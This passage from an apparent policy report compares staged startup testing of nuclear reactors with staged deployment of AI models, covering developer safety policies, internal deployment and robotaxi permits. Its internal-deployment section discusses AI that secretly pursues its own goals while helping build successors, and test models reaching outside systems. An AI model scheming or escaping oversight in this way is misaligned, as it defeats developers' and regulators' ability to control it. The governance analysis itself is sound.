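Eisenhut attributes 47 percent of these trips to people's work during testing, maintenance and other activities, often combined with an equipment problem, and 40 percent to equipment alone. Operators triggered the other 13 percent manually. About one trip in six happened below 5 percent power, where plants are hard to control during startup.

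The NRC's *Trends and Patterns Analysis* (1986) covers 19 reactors licensed from 1983 to 1985. It counts events from the day each reactor received its operating licence, so it includes those during fuel loading and startup tests.

| Type of event | Rate in the first months | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable events | More than 8 a month at about half of the reactors, about 3 at the others | About 3 a month at every reactor with more than a year of operation |
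| Activation of the reactor protection system | About 2.5 a month at seven reactors, about 1 at the other twelve | None |
| Activation of engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling | Different at each reactor, but about half of all events | Usually a fall after four to eight months |

The protection system sometimes activated without moving any control rods, so these figures are not quite trip rates. Vogtle 3 tripped five times in the 147 days of its power ascension, or about once a month, which matches the lower of the two rates from the 1980s.

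Reactors that were their company's first had more events than others. Five of these eight reactors had more than eight events a month, and the other three were close to that rate. The number of events in a reactor's first two months was a fair predictor of the number in the rest of its first year, so the NRC study recommends using early counts to decide which plants need closer attention.

Reportable events may have fallen because staff found and repaired early faults, because operators gained experience, or because they ran fewer tests. The study did not identify root causes, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Activations of the protection system did not become rarer, which suggests that many causes of trips persist after the startup program.

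Neither set of figures shows what share of faults startup testing finds. Calculating that share requires the number of faults that staff miss, which nobody knows because some are never discovered. Suppose staff find 30 faults during startup and two more appear later. Testing seems to have found 94 percent of the faults, but if another 20 are still hidden, it found only 58 percent.

The individual cases below cannot give a detection rate either, though they can show how testing works and how it fails. These cases are well known because they were expensive or ended in an accident, while nobody investigated the thousands of leaking valves and miswired instruments that staff repaired during startup.

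### Faults at Olkiluoto 3

Staff at Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish EPR, found faults at several stages. During hot functional tests, before fuel loading, they detected strong vibration in the surge line to the pressurizer. In *Operating experiences in OL3*, Routamo (2023) gives the vibration as an example of the experience that led to modifications at all EPRs. The plant had no radioactive fuel yet, so engineers could work on the pipe without radiation protection.

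In May 2022, two months after Olkiluoto 3 first supplied electricity, staff found loose material in the turbine's steam reheater. It had broken off plates that guide the steam. World Nuclear News' *Olkiluoto 3 test production to continue until December* reports that the repairs delayed regular production by three months. Staff found the fault during the power increase, before the reactor had run at full power.

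The reactor first reached full power in late September 2022. On 18 October its owner, TVO, announced damage inside the feedwater pumps. All four had cracks a few centimeters long in their impellers, the wheels that drive the water.

The tests themselves probably caused the cracks. According to World Nuclear News' *Finnish EPR set to resume test operation* (2022), TVO concluded that test production had run the pumps outside their normal range and put extra strain on them. Deliberate disturbances can therefore wear out equipment sooner than ordinary service would. The tests also showed that the impellers had too little margin for such conditions, and the manufacturer began making stronger ones.

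TVO said the cracks did not affect nuclear safety. It planned to restart the plant on 27 December with spare impellers in two pumps and cracked ones in the other two, one of which would be kept in reserve. After about 11 days of tests, it would shut the plant down for four weeks to inspect the pumps again. The company was willing to run with a known fault because it had investigated the cause and set a date for checking whether the cracks had grown.

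Staff found the damage during maintenance and inspection, according to TVO's *Damage has been detected in the internals of the feedwater pumps*. A pump with a small crack can still deliver its full flow, so a test that measures only flow and pressure could easily miss the crack.

### The sodium leak at Monju

Monju was a sodium-cooled prototype reactor in Japan, built to produce 714 megawatts of heat and 280 megawatts of electricity. It first went critical in April 1994. On 8 December 1995, staff were raising the power for a trip test, one of a series of tests at 40 percent of electrical output, when temperature and smoke alarms sounded. Sodium was leaking from the secondary circuit, which carried heat from the reactor's own sodium to the steam generators.

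The sodium had escaped through a thermometer. A steel sheath, called a well tube, protected the temperature sensor inside the pipe. The sheath's tip, about 15 centimeters long and one centimeter wide, had broken off, and investigators later found it downstream in the superheater, which heats steam. Mikami, Shono and Hiroi, in *Sodium Leak at Monju (I)*, attribute the break to metal fatigue from vibration.

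Liquid flowing past a tube forms eddies behind it, usually on alternate sides. These push the tube from side to side at a frequency of about 0.2 × U/d, where U is the flow speed and d is the tube's width. At Monju's full flow of 5 meters per second, the frequency is about 100 times a second. Eddies can also form on both sides at once and shake the tube back and forth along the flow. This usually begins at a quarter to a half of the flow speed that causes strong sideways vibration, so a tube stiff enough to resist sideways shaking can still fail.

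Monju's designers used an American test code whose rules apply only to evenly tapered tubes, but their tube narrowed abruptly, and they did not prevent it from vibrating in the direction of the flow. In 1991, an optional addition to another American code began to cover such vibration, but neither the reactor's owner, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), nor the manufacturers rechecked the design.

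Mikami and colleagues calculate that the cracks formed early in a previous period of operation with full sodium flow, then grew until the tube broke at 40 percent flow. The fault therefore depended on sodium flow rather than reactor power. A close inspection of the tubes after the full-flow operation might have found the cracks before any sodium escaped. Staff at Sanmen 1 inspected the structures inside the reactor vessel in this way.

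The leak and the resulting fire also revealed weak emergency procedures, which a startup program is partly meant to test. Operators judged the leak to be small and began a normal shutdown, as their manual told them to. They didn't trip the reactor until 21:20, 93 minutes after the first alarm. The ventilation ran for almost two more hours, and sodium compounds spread into neighboring rooms and passages. Operators didn't finish draining the damaged circuit until 00:15.

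About 0.7 tonnes of sodium leaked, according to Laka Foundation's *Secondary sodium leakage in the prototype fast breeder reactor Monju*. It burned holes in a ventilation duct and a steel walkway, and left a mound three meters wide on the floor. Nobody was hurt. No radioactive material escaped, because this sodium does not pass through the core, and none would have escaped at full power either. Low power reduced the decay heat, but the other two cooling circuits were working and could remove it anyway.

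PNC then lost much of the public's trust by concealing some of its videos of the damage. In 2007 the JAEA, which had taken over the reactor, replaced 42 thermometers with shorter ones that would not resonate, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Monju restarted in 2010 but soon stopped again, and it had still not been tested at full power when the government decided in 2016 to close it.

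### The shutdown rods at Ignalina and Chernobyl

The RBMK, the Soviet reactor type used at Chernobyl, is cooled by water and uses graphite to slow its neutrons. Most of its control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing section. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so using it to keep water out of the channel made each rod more effective. But when a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod began to fall, the graphite pushed this water out, and reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorber arrived.

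Staff measured the effect in November and December 1983, during the first startups of Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4 in Ukraine, according to a Soviet commission whose report appears in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). At Ignalina, a single manually controlled rod added reactivity equal to as much as 1 percent of the delayed neutron fraction, and the 24 emergency rods together added as much as 3 percent, according to a Soviet letter translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl.

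That is a reactivity of about 0.02 percent. If it had lasted, power would have taken about five minutes to double, but the rods passed through this phase within seconds. The effect was harmless in a new core at almost no power. How much it mattered depended on how many rods started from the top and on how power was distributed in the core, both of which could be very different in a reactor that had run for years.

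Operators tracked the rods with a number called the operating reactivity margin. It states how many standard rods would have the same effect as all the rods then in the core. Calculations made after the 1986 accident show how strongly a shutdown depended on it:

| Operating reactivity margin | Effect of the emergency rods |
|---|---|
| 30 rods | A large fall in reactivity |
| 15 rods, the permitted minimum | A fall of less than the delayed neutron fraction in the first six seconds |
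| 7 rods | A rise in reactivity for the first eight seconds |

The people who ran the 1983 startup tests recognized the problem they had found and proposed redesigning the rods and limiting the number that operators could withdraw completely. The design's scientific manager warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and expected a fuller analysis to find other dangerous situations.

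The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and promised restrictions. The IAEA reports that nobody imposed them, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. The engineer's proposal was also too weak, because it would have let operators withdraw 150 of the 211 rods completely and run with a margin of only three to five.

At Ignalina and Chernobyl, the people who measured the shutdown system's initial increase in reactivity could recommend changes, but the reactors went into service without those changes. The tests had no equivalent of General Electric's Level 1 criteria, which stop a power increase when a safety limit is not met. A shutdown system that first raises reactivity would be an obvious candidate for such a criterion. Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident, the authorities announced a remedy that included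 keeping nearly all the control rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island 2

Three Mile Island 2 was a pressurized-water reactor in Pennsylvania that first went critical in March 1978. During its startup tests that spring, a relief valve on the pressurizer stayed open and let coolant escape. The control room had no indicator for the valve, so the company added a lamp.

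The lamp went out when the control system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve closed. The company had added the lamp because operators could not tell what the valve was doing. With the lamp, they still could not tell, but they were more confident that they could. A simple check would have been to hold the valve open, send the signal to close and see whether the lamp went out.

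On 28 March 1979 the valve opened as designed when pressure rose, then stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the accident, the operators relied on the lamp, believed the valve was closed and disregarded other signs that it was open. The valve stayed open for more than two hours. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply because the water level in the pressurizer looked high. About half of the core melted.

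Most of this sequence had already happened at another new plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same supplier. Operators also cut back the emergency water, but after about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and closed another valve in the same line. The reactor had been running at 9 percent power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the supplier wrote warnings about the event, but the warnings never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

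The two events illustrate why low power matters. If Davis-Besse had run at 9 percent power for three days, the Way–Wigner formula gives about 1.4 megawatts of decay heat two hours after the trip, compared with about 23 megawatts for Three Mile Island 2 after three months near full power. The Davis-Besse crew therefore had far more time to find the valve before the fuel was in danger. Starting the plant in steps had given the industry a warning with little harm, but the industry did not pass it on.

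### The postponed test at Chernobyl 4

RBMK designers wanted the turbine to help cool the reactor after a loss of power. As the turbine slowed down, its generator would briefly power the pumps until diesel generators took over. The plant's safety case relied on this, but Chernobyl 4 went into service in December 1983 before anyone had tested it there. The Soviet commission says staff should do such a test during commissioning, at different power levels.

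A test at Chernobyl 3 in 1982 had shown that the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. Engineers modified the equipment and tested it again in 1984 and 1985, and the 1986 test was another attempt. The reactors therefore ran for several years with an emergency function that had failed its first test.

The delay also made the test more dangerous. In an RBMK with fresh fuel, losing all the cooling water would have lowered reactivity by about twice the delayed neutron fraction. Once the fuel had aged and staff had removed the first core's extra absorbers, the same loss would have raised reactivity by four to five times that fraction. If the test had been run in December 1983, a mistake would probably have been much less serious, because extra steam would have slowed the chain reaction.

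On 25 April 1986, operators reduced the reactor to half power and disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked for a postponement, so the reactor kept supplying power until 23:10, with its emergency cooling disconnected for about nine hours.

Shortly after midnight, while operators were switching between control systems, power dropped to 30 megawatts. They could raise it only to 200, less than a third of the 700 they needed for the test. Xenon had built up in the core and was absorbing neutrons, so they had to withdraw more control rods. A calculation after the accident puts the operating reactivity margin at eight rods, about half the permitted minimum.

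Low power, normally the safe place to begin a test, was unsafe here. During a first startup, an RBMK contains no xenon and is fairly easy to control. This reactor had been running at higher power for a day, which left xenon unevenly spread through its very large core. The automatic system that balanced power between parts of the core worked only above 10 percent power, and the reactor was at 200 megawatts, or about 6 percent. Operators had to rely on detectors outside the core, which could not show where inside it the power was concentrated.

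The staff went ahead, and at 01:23:04 they closed the valves that fed steam to the turbine. The pumps powered by the turbine began to slow. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nearly all the control rods began to fall from the top. Within three seconds power had passed 530 megawatts. By 01:24 the control room staff had recorded severe shocks, and the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom of the core.

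The IAEA thinks the falling rods were probably a decisive factor but says nobody knows for certain what started the surge. In 1992 it also corrected its 1986 account, which had relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators. The plant's rules did not ban running below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had authorized the disconnection of emergency cooling.

The agency still condemns the decision to change the test on the spot. When the staff could not reach the planned power, they should have stopped and had someone evaluate the new conditions. Nobody outside the plant had to approve the test. The managers treated it as a test of electrical equipment, and Soviet rules did not require them to consult the reactor's designers or the regulator. An outside reviewer who knew about the 1983 measurements might have objected to running with so many rods withdrawn.

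### Faults that no startup test would reach

The Chernobyl core also shows how an accurate test result can go out of date. Staff who measured the effect of steam in the new core would have found that it lowered reactivity. That effect changed as the fuel aged, and only repeated measurements could have tracked the change.

Startup tests cannot detect corrosion that develops later. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimeters of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimeter thick to hold the pressure. The plant had been in commercial operation for 24 years, and the cavity did not exist when it started up.

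Other faults are present from the start but matter only in an accident. World Nuclear News' *Faulty seals replaced in Olkiluoto EPR* reports that TVO found defective seals in several places at Olkiluoto 3 and could not guarantee that the affected equipment would work after a loss of coolant. Running at full power would not have revealed the defects, because it does not expose the equipment to the hot, wet conditions that follow a pipe break. Staff have to find such faults by inspection or by testing samples in a steam chamber.

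Rare failures are hard to find even when staff can test the equipment directly. Suppose a relief valve sticks in one of every 50 openings and opens ten times during startup. The chance of seeing it stick at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Even if it opened 20 times without sticking, staff could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 14 percent.

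Combinations of failures are rarer still. At Three Mile Island 2, the main feedwater supply failed, closed valves blocked the backup supply for the first eight minutes, the relief valve stuck and the crew misread the situation. Suppose, for illustration, that the relief valve sticks once in 50 openings, the backup supply is blocked one time in 100 and the crew misreads the situation one time in five. If these are independent, all three coincide once in 25,000 openings. Ten openings during startup would then have a one in 2,500 chance of revealing the combination.

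The company had better ways to reduce this risk than waiting for the combination to appear. The equipment that purifies the feedwater probably started the sequence. It had caused repeated trouble for 18 months, starting before fuel loading, and had never been effectively repaired. The company also believed that water in the cooling circuit had reached its boiling point in an incident a year earlier. But it did not stress to its operators how dangerous this was, and they had no specific training for boiling in the core.

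Startup tests are also a poor measure of how operators will respond to a surprise. In a planned test, the crew has read the procedure, knows which valve will close and has extra engineers in the room. The accident at Three Mile Island began at four in the morning, three months after the plant entered commercial operation, and the crew had to work out what was happening while more than a hundred alarms sounded.

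## How access to new AI systems is widened in stages

AI developers also widen access to a new system in steps, a practice called staged deployment. Usually the developer's own staff use the system first, followed by a few outside organizations, then paying customers, and finally the public. At each step, the developer can change who uses the system, what it may do, and which safeguards limit it.

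### More users, more permissions, different safeguards

| Stage | Who gets access | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and automated systems | The developer | Its own tests during and after training |
| Selected outside users | Vetted companies, agencies and researchers | The developer, sometimes with a government | Tests of dangerous abilities, checks on each user |
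| Paying tiers | Subscribers and business customers | The developer | Tests of the safeguards, experience with earlier users |
| The public | Anyone with an account | The developer | Much the same, with a published summary |
| Released weights | Anyone who downloads the model | The developer | Tests before release, ideally including altered copies |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. People who have them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back, whereas it can withdraw access at every earlier stage.

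**Permissions and autonomy** can grow without any change in the number of users. A chatbot can give bad advice about a purchase, but an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, can make the purchase itself. An agent has more autonomy the longer it works without a person checking. The developer chooses which tools to offer and tests the agent on trial tasks, but users choose which accounts to connect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the abilities of such systems depend on prompts, tools and other software around them. The developer therefore cannot test every combination its customers will create.

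Developers can loosen or tighten safeguards. Many use classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to adjust them for selected partners, after checking how trustworthy each partner was and how beneficial its work would be. A small group may therefore get a more dangerous version than the public, so the number of users alone is a poor measure of risk.

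### GPT-2 and the first scaling policy

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld the largest version because people might use it for spam or fake news. It released the weights of four versions in order of size:

| Month in 2019 | Number of weights | Increase over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times |
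| August | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the third version a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10 and text from the largest version 6.91. OpenAI considered this difference small, which made it more willing to release the largest version. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

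The evidence influenced the next step, but it was incomplete. OpenAI could not see how people used the weights on their own computers, so it could easily have overlooked misuse. Two graduate students had also published a similar full-size model in August, so withholding the original had less effect after that.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required staff to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Staff also had to test every three months to catch improvements made after training. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, notes that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

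The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose a model passes its tests at an effective compute of C. If the buffer is right, the dangerous ability will not appear before 6C. The next tests come at 4C, and effective compute could grow by another 50% after that before the model became dangerous.

This only works if staff can predict a model's abilities from compute. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

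### The safety policies of three developers

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, the company lists its own plans separately from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

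Anthropic introduced this split in February 2026 and dropped its promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead and has no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Critics can reply that a company will rarely be sure nobody is close behind.

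Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards, but they must approve it in advance if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

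OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical", in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

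The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels and uses tests meant to give early warning that a model is nearing one. If a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the model is released outside the company. For some AI research abilities, they must also write one before large-scale internal use. Google's own governance bodies review the safety case.

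All three developers choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and make the final decision. Outside reviewers can criticize the reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on an employee survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

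### What set the pace for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that access was limited because the model could find security flaws in software. An early start gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By early June, the program had grown to roughly 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

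On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary Fable users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government.

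Safety evidence probably decided who got the version with fewer safeguards, but commercial considerations are easier to see in the terms for everyone else. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that business customers who paid by usage could use Fable 5 immediately. Most subscribers could use it at no extra cost until 22 June, and would then need credits until Anthropic could make it a standard part of their plans again. A safety test would not normally produce such a schedule. Anthropic was also preparing for a possible stock market listing.

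The US government then interrupted the plan with an export control order in June, after which Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access.

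By 27 June, Anthropic had permission to restore access for selected organizations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) attributes the block to national security concerns. The government controlled the pace for those roughly two weeks, but it stepped in after the release, whereas a reactor regulator with a hold point decides before the power rises.

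Anthropic widened access again on 21 August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers could use Mythos 5 inside the company's Claude Security product, and that the model would soon be available in partners' security tools. Putting the model inside a product limits what customers can do with it, so more people can use it without getting full access.

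Outside testing did not grow along with access. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. This was the first time it had done so for one of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. They can also start tasks without being asked. Fortune reported that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

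Users who paid more got access earlier. They are not necessarily more careful with an agent, so the choice of first users seems commercial. Competition also added pressure to widen access quickly, since Meta was offering a similar agent called Muse.

Widening access in an order chosen for commercial reasons can still make a release safer. With fewer users at first, OpenAI could notice faults such as mistaken purchases and correct them before many more people relied on the agents. The three months between the two steps could have served this purpose, but only if OpenAI had decided what results would delay the second step. Without such criteria, a developer can learn a lot from a limited release and still let its sales team choose when to open the next tier.

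### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The threshold for automated research matters most for Anthropic's own use of its models. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if AI capabilities improve at twice the previous pace, AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

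Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year, or 9² = 81-fold at twice the pace. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. In six months, effective compute grows threefold at the old pace but ninefold at the new one, so each report has to cover a much larger change.

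On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

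METR had published two studies on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than twofold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

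The other study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for METR's judgment.

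Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. Its policy instead lists work it will do:

- ambitious research on securing its models against the best-equipped attackers
- complete logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models
- systematic assessments of whether its models have harmful tendencies
- internal searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get around safeguards, that work better than its paid outside testers
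- risk reports on progress, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished a version of the jailbreak work on 6 October, before it announced that it had met the threshold. In the November filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom.

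The policy also requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model above this threshold. Anthropic based its decision on future models, so it could argue that no existing model triggers this rule.

Acting on a forecast is sensible, because a company that waited for measurements would respond only after research had already sped up. But how the company responds also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI, and that it will not slow down alone. On this reading, the company's commercial plan depends on the same acceleration that its threshold is meant to warn about.

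### Internal deployment

Internal deployment gets the least outside review of any stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. The paper argues that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and that competition may lead companies to keep some of them internal permanently.

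An internal system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. Staff can give it the most valuable work, including research on its successors. Stix and colleagues worry particularly about a system that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build the next one. A fault introduced this way could spread to later models before any outsider had tested the first. Keeping a model internal does not contain it, since even models under test have reached outside systems.

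Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed. Staff may already have been using the model for some time by then. METR saw much more than the public did, but only because Anthropic gave it access.

Stix and colleagues compare internal deployment with the early stages of other dangerous technologies, including nuclear reactor research and development. In the United States, a company needs an NRC licence or DOE authorization to run a test reactor, even if it never sells power, but it needs no similar permission to run a new AI model internally. The researchers give more attention to rules for dangerous microbes, toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, which they consider closer to AI in how fast and irreversibly harm can spread.

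They recommend that developers test a model for secret scheming before internal use, limit who may use it and for what, and set up one team to monitor its use and a separate board to oversee decisions. They also want developers to share key information with governments and plan jointly for emergencies. These recommendations are addressed to companies and would be voluntary unless a government made them law.

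### Robotaxis in California

California's rules for robotaxis are the clearest case of regulators controlling the expansion of an AI system. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to operate the cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits to carry passengers and charge fares.

| Permit | Agency | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
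| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test with a trained person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody at the wheel |
| Deployment | DMV | Offer the cars for public use in approved areas and conditions |
| Pilot, with or without a driver | CPUC | Carry passengers for free |
| Deployment, with or without a driver | CPUC | Carry passengers for a fare |

To test cars without a driver, a company must certify that it has already tested them in controlled conditions like those they will meet on the road. It must also have a remote link to each car and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. To carry passengers without a driver, it needs a passenger safety plan and must send the CPUC regular data. The company supplies most of the evidence, as at a nuclear plant.

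On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars obstructed emergency crews. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

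On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters). The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

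The DMV reversed the expansion within weeks, but it had approved the service before anyone knew how the car would behave with a person trapped underneath it. The permit system also relied on Cruise to report the accident honestly, which is a weakness of any hold point where the company supplies the evidence.

Waymo kept its permits and expanded area by area. The CPUC approved paid service in Los Angeles and on the peninsula south of San Francisco in March 2024, and the DMV approved much larger parts of the Bay Area and Southern California in November 2025. Across the United States, Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and the company reported more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. According to Waymo, over 127 million miles its cars had 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

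A larger fleet also revealed a new problem. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. The cars could cross junctions with dark lights, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation, and the company said a surge of these requests caused delays. Even a careful small trial could have missed this problem, because a few cars would not have caused a surge.

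### What the law requires

Governments require much less before developers release a general AI model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it examines have relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment and limiting what AI systems may do.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in another way. Signatories must:

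- write a safety framework that says in advance which risks are acceptable
- run lighter tests at trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, user access or the tools a model can use
- go ahead with development, release or use only if they judge the risk acceptable
- send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time they put it on the market
- report serious incidents within set deadlines.

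The code also lists staged access as a possible safeguard, in which vetted users get access first and more users are added as monitoring results come in. The developer still decides on each step. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every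 three months. The law gives the state no power to approve or refuse a step in deployment.

Some researchers have proposed giving regulators that power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually authorize the release of high-risk models based on independent tests, and require more tests or safeguards if the results were not good enough. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modeled on the certification of new aircraft types, would also require developers to get permission before training. It lists unauthorized deployment, for example inside the company, among the main difficulties, and warns that nobody yet has a complete list of what a model must demonstrate, or reliable experiments to demonstrate it.

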